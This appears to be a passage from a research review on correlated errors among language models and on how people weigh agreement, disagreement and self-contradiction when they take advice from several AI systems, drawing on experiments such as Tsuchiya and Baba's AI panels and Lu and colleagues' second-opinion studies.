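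Correlation does not always make the majority less accurate. In another example from Sasahara and colleagues, three advisers are all right in 50% of cases, two are right in 30%, and all are wrong in the remaining 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than if the advisers were independent. But a unanimous answer is right only 71% of the time, while a 2–1 majority is always right. The example is artificial, but it shows that a unanimous answer can be weaker evidence than a majority answer if advisers tend to fail together.

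### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

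If two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. With more options, independent models would often make different mistakes, so agreement would be stronger evidence that they were right. That advantage nearly disappears if most models choose the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

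Researchers often summarise the overlap in models' errors as a number of "effective votes", which is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) for *N* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

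All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Two independent models with the same average accuracy would be wrong about 10% of the time when they agreed, assuming they spread their errors evenly over the two wrong labels. Agreement among all nine models was therefore about as reliable as agreement between two independent models would have been.

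Disagreement was still a useful warning, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any model disagreed with it. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models judging similar material were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Errors overlapped even more in *Unanimously Bullish*, where share-trading calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had an error correlation of 0.96 and were together worth 1.03 votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the models' errors had been independent.

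Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem. Claude and Gemini were the most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's study. Models from the same company can also fall into separate groups. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four OpenAI models tried to identify the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with the two older models.

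Asking one model repeatedly adds even less evidence. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers, which would make five runs worth between 1.02 and 1.6 independent votes. Repetition shows which answer the model gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, more runs only make it look more certain. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a difficult science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

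Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number of problems.

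Because of this overlap, one good model can beat a majority. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. To benefit from this, a user would need to know in advance which model was best, but the researchers could identify it only by marking the answers. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a user would have had no way to tell which one.

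A panel can still help if its members fail on different questions. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members that largely duplicated the others. Although the replacements were individually less accurate, panel accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

### Averaging numerical estimates

Many tools give a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose two tools estimate the cost of a repair at $100 and $140, and the bill comes to $115. The estimates are off by $15 and $25, or $20 on average. Their average, $120, is off by only $5. Averaging works here because the true cost lies between the estimates, so the errors partly cancel.

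If the bill had been $90, both estimates would have been too high, by $10 and $50. Their average would have been $30 too high, which is also the average size of the two errors. Averaging is therefore no more accurate than the typical estimate when all the estimates err in the same direction. It still reduces the risk of a very large error, which matters if a $50 error is more than five times as bad as a $10 error.

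The average can also be worse than the better of the two estimates. If the bill were $105, the average would be off by $15 and the lower estimate by only $5. Someone who can tell which tool is closer should use that one, but Tsuchiya and Baba note that people who choose between opinions rarely do better than simple averaging.

Language models often err in the same direction, which limits how much averaging can reduce error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the effective-votes formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

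### Weighting by reliability

A simple average treats both tools as equally reliable. Suppose instead that the first tool's errors have a standard deviation of $10 and the second's $20, that the errors are independent, and that neither tool is systematically too high or too low. The best weights are then proportional to 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. These values are 1/100 and 1/400, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. If the tools estimate $100 and $140, the combined estimate is 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $140, or $108.

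This estimate has a standard deviation of about $8.90, slightly better than the first tool alone. The standard deviation of a simple average is about $11.20, so giving the less reliable tool equal weight is worse than using the first tool alone. These figures describe accuracy over many repairs, and for the $115 repair the simple average happened to be closer.

Shared errors change the weights too. If the two tools' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weights would be 1 and 0. The user would do best to ignore the second tool, because its estimate would add nothing useful to the first's.

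Weighting also assumes that both tools estimate the same thing. If their errors are independent, the difference between these two estimates should have a standard deviation of about $22. If the errors also follow a bell curve, a gap of $40 or more is not unusual and would occur about once in 14 cases. If the estimates were $100 and $200, the gap would be about four and a half standard deviations, which should occur less than once in 100,000 cases. A gap that large might mean that one tool is pricing only the parts while the other includes labour, or that one has the wrong model of car. The weighted average of $120 would then be a poor estimate of either cost.

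People seem to do something similar with their senses. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people combined information from two senses, such as sight and touch, and gave more weight to the more reliable one. When the two diverged strongly, people stopped combining them and treated them as having separate causes. But people have a lifetime of experience with how reliable their eyes and hands are, and they have no such experience with a new AI tool.

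### What a user would need to know

To apply these rules, a user would need to know how often each tool is right on similar cases, separately for each answer it can give. They would also need to know how common each answer is and how much the tools' errors overlap. For numerical estimates, they would need to know the typical size and direction of each tool's errors.

Users seldom have this information. All three brain-bleed tools had regulatory clearance in Europe and the US, though their detection rates differed greatly, and two of the vendors took part only on condition of anonymity. Järlevi and colleagues also cite an evaluation of 100 commercial radiology products that found peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness for only 36. Measuring how much two products' errors overlap requires running both on the same cases, and few studies do this.

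Without such information, people may treat agreement as stronger evidence than it is. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right equally often whether or not its parts agreed, but participants followed it more often when they saw them agree. Even Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of equally accurate models do not quite meet the formula's conditions, because the models learned from the same data.

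An organisation could avoid most of these assumptions by recording how often each combination of outputs turns out to be right. A hospital with two tools would need separate counts for cases flagged by both, by only one and by neither. In Kohli's study, the estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 items with known answers. But if 4.5% of patients have a bleed, 200 scans would include only about nine bleeds, and an update to either tool could make the record obsolete.

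## How people combine advice from several AI systems

Psychologists studied how people combine advice from several humans long before anyone could consult several AI tools. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) cites research in which people discounted advice far from their own opinion because they gave that opinion too much weight. Suppose a car owner expects a repair to cost $100, and three mechanics estimate $110, $120 and $200. The owner will probably give little weight to the $200 estimate, even if it comes from the only mechanic who has looked under the car.

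The owner is also likely to pick the mechanic who seems most trustworthy, although averaging the estimates usually works at least as well. David Budescu and colleagues found that people lose confidence as their advisors' opinions spread further apart, so the owner will feel less sure than if the estimates had been $110, $115 and $120.

These habits can be sensible, since the $200 estimate may be a mistake and a wide spread is a reason for doubt. But people don't always show them. Rebholz (2023) analyzed how people used three pieces of advice that arrived together and found no evidence that they weighted one piece more than another.

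If a question has a yes-or-no answer, no advice is more distant than any other, and people can't average the answers, so they have to choose one. The open questions are how much the number of advisors on each side matters and how a split affects people's confidence.

Across thirteen studies, Xue, Puntoni and Mellers found that consumers considered a combination of algorithms more accurate than a single algorithm (*Wisdom of the Algorithmic Crowd*). In *One Versus Many*, Taudien, Schiffels and colleagues (2024) gave 192 people a combined prediction and showed some of them the individual predictions behind it. Those who saw the individual predictions gave more weight to the combined one, although it already included the individual predictions.

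### A second opinion on every case

Lu and colleagues tested what happens when people see a second opinion next to an AI's answer. In each of three experiments, American crowd workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Participants saw the AI's answer before giving any of their own, so the researchers measured overreliance and underreliance across all cases, not only conflicts.

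For the first experiment, which had 428 participants, the researchers collected second opinions from workers who had judged the same reviews without the AI. One group of participants saw only the AI's answers. The other three groups also saw opinions from workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

In all three of those groups, overreliance fell and underreliance rose, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. With the peers who agreed with the AI most often, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these changes would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points (0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5). At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

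Participants followed the AI less often when a peer disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. Lu and colleagues' statistical model lets us estimate the effect for a typical participant and review. Compared with having no second opinion, disagreement from one of the most agreeable peers lowered the chance of following the AI from 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong. Agreement from a peer did not make people follow the AI more.

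A peer's disagreement was also a weak sign that the AI was wrong. The published agreement rates imply that the least agreeable peers were right about only 42% of the reviews, which is worse than guessing. When one of them disagreed with the AI, the AI was right 74% of the time, compared with 78% when they agreed. Even when one of the most agreeable peers disagreed, the AI was right 57% of the time. A participant with no view of their own would therefore have done best by following the AI every time.

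Lu and colleagues suggest that participants used disagreement as a shortcut for judging the AI's overall accuracy. Consistent with this, on reviews that the AI got wrong, participants who saw the two kinds of peer that agreed with the AI less often were less likely to follow the AI, even when the peer agreed with it.

Participants also worked fast. Half of them finished the whole experiment in under three minutes, which is too little time to read 20 reviews of 280 to 300 words each. Most people must have skimmed or skipped the text, leaving them with little except the opinions to go on. People who had studied the reviews might have used a disagreement as a reason to look again, as some clinicians do.

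The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion matters. The researchers used the same human judgements but told some participants that the judgements came from another AI, trained with a different algorithm. The label made no significant difference overall. People who saw a second "AI" that often agreed with the first did not significantly reduce their overreliance, but they were less accurate than people who saw no second opinion. The experiment tested only the label, and a real second AI would probably share more errors with the first than a human would.

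### Second opinions on request

Second opinions did the most harm when they contradicted an AI that was right. If people have some sense of when the AI is wrong, they could avoid part of this harm by asking for a second opinion only when they doubt the AI. In their third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues replaced the automatic second opinion with a button people could press to request one.

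Most participants never pressed the button. Thirty-one people in the group whose peers often agreed used it at least once, as did 44 in the group whose peers rarely agreed. Among all participants who had the button, underreliance still rose, overreliance did not fall significantly, and accuracy did not change significantly.

The results looked better for the 31 people who did ask. They followed wrong AI answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for demographically similar people who had no button, and their underreliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% in the matched group, but this difference was not significant. Among the 44 people who asked peers who rarely agreed, overreliance fell and underreliance rose, as in the earlier experiments.

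People who asked did so slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (in the frequently agreeing group, 51% of reviews against 47%), so they may have had a slight ability to spot its errors. But people who press the button may already be more careful than those who don't, and matching the two groups by age or education cannot remove that difference. The comparison that includes everyone is more reliable, and it shows no sign that the button improved decisions.

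Many people already choose to consult a second AI. In interviews for *LLMartini* (2025), users of several language models rated the need to use more than one at 5.5 out of 7 on average. For factual questions, they typically used one or two models to verify an answer. For writing tasks, they compared more outputs and often merged parts of them.

### One, three or five AI advisors

Tsuchiya and Baba studied AI panels, in which one person sees advice from several AIs on the same decision. They recruited 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions in one of three tasks: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

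In the main study, 260 participants each had one, three or five AI advisors, the 70%-accurate decision trees described earlier. Participants answered, read each AI's prediction and a short explanation, and answered again. The researchers asked them to tick the features each AI had relied on, to make sure they read the explanations. Participants saw the correct answers only for three practice cases, so they had almost no chance to learn how accurate the AIs were.

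Participants were right in 64% of cases on average before seeing any advice. Advice from three AIs improved accuracy more than advice from one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task, although the difference on the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064).

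Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that small panels of AIs help and larger ones add nothing. The benefit of three AIs is reasonably clear, but each group had only about 30 people, and a non-significant result for five AIs does not show that five are worse than three. Participants with five AIs may also have done poorly because they had to read 250 explanations and complete a check on each one. The models had also learned from the same 500 cases, so the fourth and fifth probably added little information.

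On the dating task, the typical participant with three AIs was still less accurate than any one of those AIs, and could have reached 70% by copying one of them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model to separate two possible reasons for such results: people may use too little AI advice, or they may be unable to tell good advice from bad. It also examines the alternative of collecting human and AI answers independently and combining them by a rule. For example, a second person could settle disagreements between the first person and the AI, without knowing what either had said. If people are right 64% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, this rule gives the right answer 73% of the time, which is about what the income group achieved with three AIs.

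### Unanimous and divided panels

Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study reacted more to how much the AIs agreed than to how many there were. The researchers counted a participant as relying on a panel of AIs if they followed its majority, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are measured here against the majority's answer.

| Three AIs | RAIR, unanimous | RAIR, 2–1 split | RSR, unanimous | RSR, 2–1 split |
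|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

On the income task, people accepted nearly all correct unanimous advice but also gave up four in five of their right answers when a unanimous panel was wrong. When the panel split, they relied more on their own judgment in both situations. RAIR and RSR add up to between 0.91 and 1.11 for every task and both kinds of panel, which is close to 1, the sum that indicates no ability to tell right advice from wrong. Unanimity therefore made people more willing to switch but not noticeably better at choosing when.

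That willingness helped on some tasks but not others. Accuracy rose after unanimous advice on the reoffending and dating tasks, so the panels must have corrected more answers than they spoiled. Participants in those tasks still rejected over 40% of the correct unanimous advice that contradicted them, and would have been more accurate if they had followed unanimous advice more often. Some had reasons that had little to do with accuracy, such as one participant in the reoffending task who wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility".

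When a unanimous panel disagreed with participants on the income task, they switched to its answer 84% of the time, but their accuracy did not improve. The reported averages imply that the panel was right in only about half of those conflicts. If the AIs' errors had been independent of each other and of the participants' errors, the panel would have been right in nearly 90%. People and AIs probably agreed on the easy profiles, leaving conflicts over unusual ones, which models trained on the same data could all get wrong. The paper's general conclusion that high consensus fosters overreliance therefore fits the income task better than the other two tasks.

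With five AIs, Tsuchiya and Baba could also compare different kinds of split. The next table gives the share of conflicts in which participants switched from their own answer to the majority's, for all panel sizes.

| Majority's lead | Vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 1 | 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 1 | 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 | 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
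| 3 | 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 | 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

On every task, people followed a majority less often when it had dissenters than when fewer AIs produced the same lead. If advisors are equally accurate and independent, only the lead should matter, so rows with the same lead should look alike. On the reoffending and dating tasks, four AIs against one moved people about as much as a single AI did, although a 4–1 vote should be much stronger evidence. The rows for different panel sizes come from different people, and the researchers did not test these comparisons. But the pattern is the same on all three tasks, which suggests that people respond to the proportion of AIs that agree as well as to the lead.

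### What one dissenter changes

A lone dissenter can make people much less likely to conform to a group. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to make an easy visual judgement after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors in roughly a third of trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that a single ally reduced this rate to about 5.5%.

When one of the five AIs dissented, making the vote 4–1 instead of 5–0, switching fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. On income it fell from 88% to 74%, which was not significant. The dissenter thus had the least influence on the income participants, who relied on the AIs most.

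If most of the AIs disagree with the participant on a yes-or-no question, any AI that dissents from that majority must agree with the participant. The experiment therefore can't show whether people became more independent because the panel was no longer unanimous or because one AI agreed with them. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a question with three or more possible answers and having the dissenting AI give one that neither the majority nor the participant chose. The dissent also weakened the evidence for the majority's answer, so some of the increase in independence was reasonable.

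Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because they encourage reflection, but their own results on reoffending are a reason for caution. Participants ended up right in 67% of their conflicts with a unanimous panel but in only 37% of their conflicts with a 4–1 majority. The dissenter made them reject correct advice more often (RAIR fell from 0.68 to 0.35) and did not help them keep more of their right answers (RSR was 0.58 without a dissenter and 0.50 with one). On income, they resolved 75% of conflicts correctly with a 4–1 majority and 56% with a unanimous panel, but that difference was not significant. A dissenting view may help people resist a wrong majority, but it may equally lead them to ignore a right one.

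### Whether hesitation at 3–2 is a mistake

When five AIs split 3–2, their advice did not improve people's accuracy on any task. Confidence, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on the income task and from 3.5 to 3.1 on the reoffending task. The small drop on the dating task was not significant. After unanimous advice, confidence rose on every task. Tsuchiya and Baba describe people faced with a near-even split as confused, and think such splits explain why larger panels failed to improve accuracy.

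A 3–2 split among AIs gives people little reason to change their minds, because it is only as informative as one AI's answer if the AIs' errors are independent. If a participant who is right 64% of the time disagrees with a 3–2 majority, the majority has only a 57% chance of being right. A participant with good reason to feel surer than usual about the case should therefore keep their answer.

Participants seemed to undervalue a narrow majority, since they followed a single AI more often than a narrow majority on every task. This would be an error if the two were equally good evidence, but AIs are more likely to split on hard cases, where each is less reliable, so some extra caution was justified.

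On the income task, participants kept their own answer in 70% of conflicts with a 3–2 majority and were right in 56% of those conflicts, so keeping it probably helped. On the reoffending and dating tasks, they kept their answer in 79% and 72% of conflicts but were right in only 45% and 38%. Switching more often would probably have helped on these two tasks, but each participant saw few such conflicts and could not have known in advance where switching would help.

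The loss of confidence is harder to judge. A 3–2 majority that supports the same participant should raise their chance of being right from 64% to about 81%. Someone who used the vote perfectly would be right about 70% of the time, averaged over cases where it supported them and cases where it contradicted them. Their confidence should therefore rise a little, but the participants' confidence fell. That would be an error if they were reacting only to the disagreement itself, but not if they inferred from the split that the case was hard or realised that they had been too sure at the start. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also did not let participants look for more information, which is the most useful response to a near-even vote.

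### Three reasons for following a majority

In their comments, participants gave three reasons for following the AIs. Some thought the majority was probably right. One wrote that after the AI had repeatedly contradicted them, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Others felt pressure: "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring." A few described counting votes, including one who changed an answer "when thinking in terms of majority voting".

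People could behave differently depending on which of these accounts is right. Someone who follows the majority because several sources have reached the same conclusion should stop caring about the majority after learning that the AIs are copies of one model. Someone who counts votes by habit might go on counting the copies, and someone who feels outnumbered might still give in. The experiment did not test this because nobody told the participants that their AIs were copies.

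There is little evidence that people switched because of pressure from the AIs. Average ratings of pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether people switched more often if they felt more pressure or thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves. Pressure was related to switching in one of nine groups (reoffending with five AIs), and perceived intelligence was related to it in two (income with five AIs and reoffending with three). About one of these 18 tests would be significant by chance.

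They also argue that vote counting cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy did not rise steadily with panel size. This argument is weak, because people who counted votes perfectly would also gain little from two more AIs that mostly repeated the errors of the first three.

Any social pressure from the AIs might increase if they seemed more human, so in a second study, 88 new participants received advice from three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. In a separate check, people rated such AIs as having much more personality than the plain ones (4.1 against 1.4 on the same scale). Neither accuracy nor reliance differed significantly from the results for the plain three-AI panels. However, with about 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, and the comparison group had taken part earlier.

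Participants with the human-like AIs felt more in control on the income task and found the AIs more useful on the dating task. But these were the only two significant differences in 30 comparisons. In both cases, the plain three-AI panel used for comparison had received lower ratings than the plain panels of one and five AIs, so its unusually low ratings could explain the differences.

Other research has produced mixed findings on whether people conform to machines. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one robot version of Asch's experiment that found no significant conformity, another that did, and a third study in which children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people discussed social issues with varying numbers of AI agents. Groups of agents changed participants' opinions more than a single agent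 did, and participants reported more pressure to conform. Because social issues have no answer that can be checked, participants may have cared more about fitting in than they would when predicting an income.

Whether people see AIs as part of their group may matter too. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it did not. In the experiment reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, but were more willing to adopt expressions close to the group's norm. People might therefore be drawn to an answer because most of the AIs agree on it, yet resist it because it comes from AIs.

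### How people interpret agreement between AIs

How much weight people give to agreement among AIs can also depend on why they think the AIs agree. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss factual statements and questions of value with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. Some participants faced three agents that opposed them throughout. Others had two agents that supported them and one that opposed them. A third group started with the same split, but the supporting agents changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

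On factual statements, people opposed by all three agents changed their opinions fastest and furthest. Those with one opposing agent and two supporting agents changed least. People whose supporting agents changed sides gained confidence later, and by the end were more confident than those who had kept their supporters. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. Since all three agents ran on the same model, their agreement may have added little real evidence. The reported results cover only opinions and confidence, so whether anyone became more accurate is unknown.

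Participants' written comments are better evidence of sensemaking than their reliance scores. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often concluded that they were coordinating, and held their original view more firmly. Some participants who had two agents on their side dismissed them as "yes-men" and considered the opposing agent more independent. When agents changed sides without giving a reason, some people became more confident, while others suspected that the agents were following each other. People could therefore treat the same vote as evidence for or against a position, depending on why they thought the agent had cast it.

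Users who suspect that similar-sounding AI systems share errors can be correct, but similar style is poor evidence of shared errors. Three agents with different names and styles may run on the same model, and two models that sound alike may have learned from different data. Users who judge independence by style could therefore give agreement between systems too much or too little weight.

### Crowd workers, simple models and yes-or-no questions

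Nobody in these experiments had professional responsibility for a decision. Tsuchiya and Baba's Japanese-speaking participants predicted American incomes in the 1990s and reoffending in Florida in the 2010s, and probably had little knowledge of their own for judging the AIs' advice. Tsuchiya and Baba note that people may conform more in unfamiliar areas. A radiologist with two conflicting tools can inspect the image and may be less inclined to count votes, though a busy radiologist might still do so.

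The AIs were also unusually simple. Each used only the seven to eleven facts that the participant saw, and all were equally accurate, unlike many commercial tools. Language models often make the same errors, so people could adopt many of those errors if they follow agreeing models as readily as participants in the income task followed unanimous decision trees. But people who use the same tools for months might learn which one to trust, which participants could hardly do in a single session without feedback.

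Yes-or-no questions may exaggerate some of these problems, since agreement can be stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from several AIs, which agreed in 55% of 682 cases. When the AIs agreed, teams switched to their answer more readily, and these switches were highly accurate. When the AIs disagreed, teams more often failed to adopt a right answer. This resembles the hesitation over split panels, but in this study the AIs' agreement was a good guide. Open questions also let people combine advice in ways a vote does not. Two AIs can each supply a correct part of an answer, and a person who compares them can keep both, as users in the *LLMartini* interviews did when they merged texts.

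## Contradictions within a single AI system

A single AI system can contradict itself by giving different answers to the same question, supporting an answer with facts that contradict it, or having parts that reach opposite verdicts. The user cannot resolve this by deciding that one system is better and following it, as they could if two systems disagreed. They have to work out what the contradiction implies about the answer, and perhaps about the system as a whole.

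### Repeated answers from one model

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how a language model's answers vary by asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 20 questions twice each. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. After one answer, the researchers reworded the question, and after the other, they asked whether the answer was correct. They compared 60 pairs of answers and found five types of inconsistency.

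| Type | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main answer | The answer and all its supporting details | China or the United States spends the most on international tourism |
| Detail volume | One answer has more supporting details | Only one answer mentions the ethics of raising a chimpanzee as a child |
| Detail content | The answers have different supporting details | Americans drink coffee as a morning ritual, or because of its colonial history |
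| Detail expansion | One answer explains a detail more fully | Only one answer adds that gluten-free products may contain extra sugar and fat |
| Paraphrasing | Only the wording | Two ways of linking coffee to a fast-paced life |

Only an inconsistency in the main answer is strictly a contradiction, since the other differences usually leave both answers true. Paraphrasing was the most common type of difference.

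The main experiment had 252 participants from the US and the UK and used a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, and then answered three questions about what they had read. They could not look anything up. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany, and gave much the same reasons for either country, such as strong universities. The researchers tested every combination and order of passages, with 18 people in each of the 14 groups.

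Conflicting passages made the AI seem less capable, by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). They also raised comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.20). Both effects are small, and the comprehension result calls for caution because average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted. The gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many passages were correct and which came first. When they analysed the groups separately, the gain was statistically significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

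"Comprehension" is also a slightly misleading name for this score. Only the United Kingdom counted as a correct answer to the first question, so someone who read one passage about Germany and remembered it perfectly still got that question wrong.

Lee and colleagues also resampled their data to simulate AI models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. The benefit of reading two passages instead of one grew as the model became more accurate. If contradictions were the main cause, the benefit should have shrunk, because two independent answers from a model that is right 98% of the time conflict in only about 4% of cases. Reading the same facts twice in different words may explain more of the benefit.

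The experiment also recorded how often people switched from their own answer to the one in most of the passages. The next table covers participants who read three passages and whose initial answer differed from the majority answer.

| | All three passages agreed | One passage dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right majority | 11 of 12 (92%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Switched to a wrong majority | 8 of 9 (89%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

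A dissenting passage lowered switching by about 20 percentage points whether the majority was right or wrong. RAIR and RSR add up to 1.03 without a dissenting passage and 1.02 with one, so the contradiction did not appear to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The groups are small, but the counts fit general caution better than the critical examination Lee and colleagues hope for. Some participants reported thinking harder, including one who wrote that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information". Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or followed the majority.

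GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but newer ones still contradict themselves, as Suzuki's tests on medical device documents showed. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers. The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, mental workload or how human the system seemed. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect, especially since it divided the participants among four questions.

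One of the four was a riddle about three unrelated girls. Keira, the oldest child in her family, has a brother, and so does Clarissa, the youngest in hers. Olive, also a youngest child, has a sister. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in one display began by naming Keira. Several of those eight then explained that Keira's brother must be younger than her. Users could have found the mistake by reading the answers closely, but would have been misled if they had only counted them.

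Outside experiments, people who ask a question again often reword it, which produces more contradictions than repeating it word for word. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that when the small model Qwen-3 8B answered a question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wording. Rewording had the larger effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set that the researchers tested. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a user of Microsoft's Copilot guessed that identical questions might get identical answers and that reworded ones might not. But identical questions can also get different answers, so a user who rephrases a question and gets a new answer cannot tell whether the wording or chance caused the change.

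### Contradictions inside one answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in one case it gave no answer. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones.

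Participants' comments suggested that explanations, sources and inconsistencies in the responses affected how much they relied on them. One participant was told that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that both cities had hosted them twice. Another wanted to know whether Tesla launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and reached the right answer. In Klein's terms, the contradiction led the participant to question a frame they might otherwise have kept.

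Encouraging people to challenge ChatGPT had less effect. When participants repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong, they kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

In the main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and the questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got them right. Participants did not know that Theta was right half the time. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

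| Theta's response | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, participants followed wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations made participants more willing to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more willing to follow right answers and less willing to follow wrong ones.

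A source can reveal a contradiction that is not apparent from the answer alone, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because its source contradicted it. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the difference may not be due entirely to the links.

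Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third claimed that the platypus is the only mammal that does not bear live young, then mentioned echidnas, which also lay eggs.

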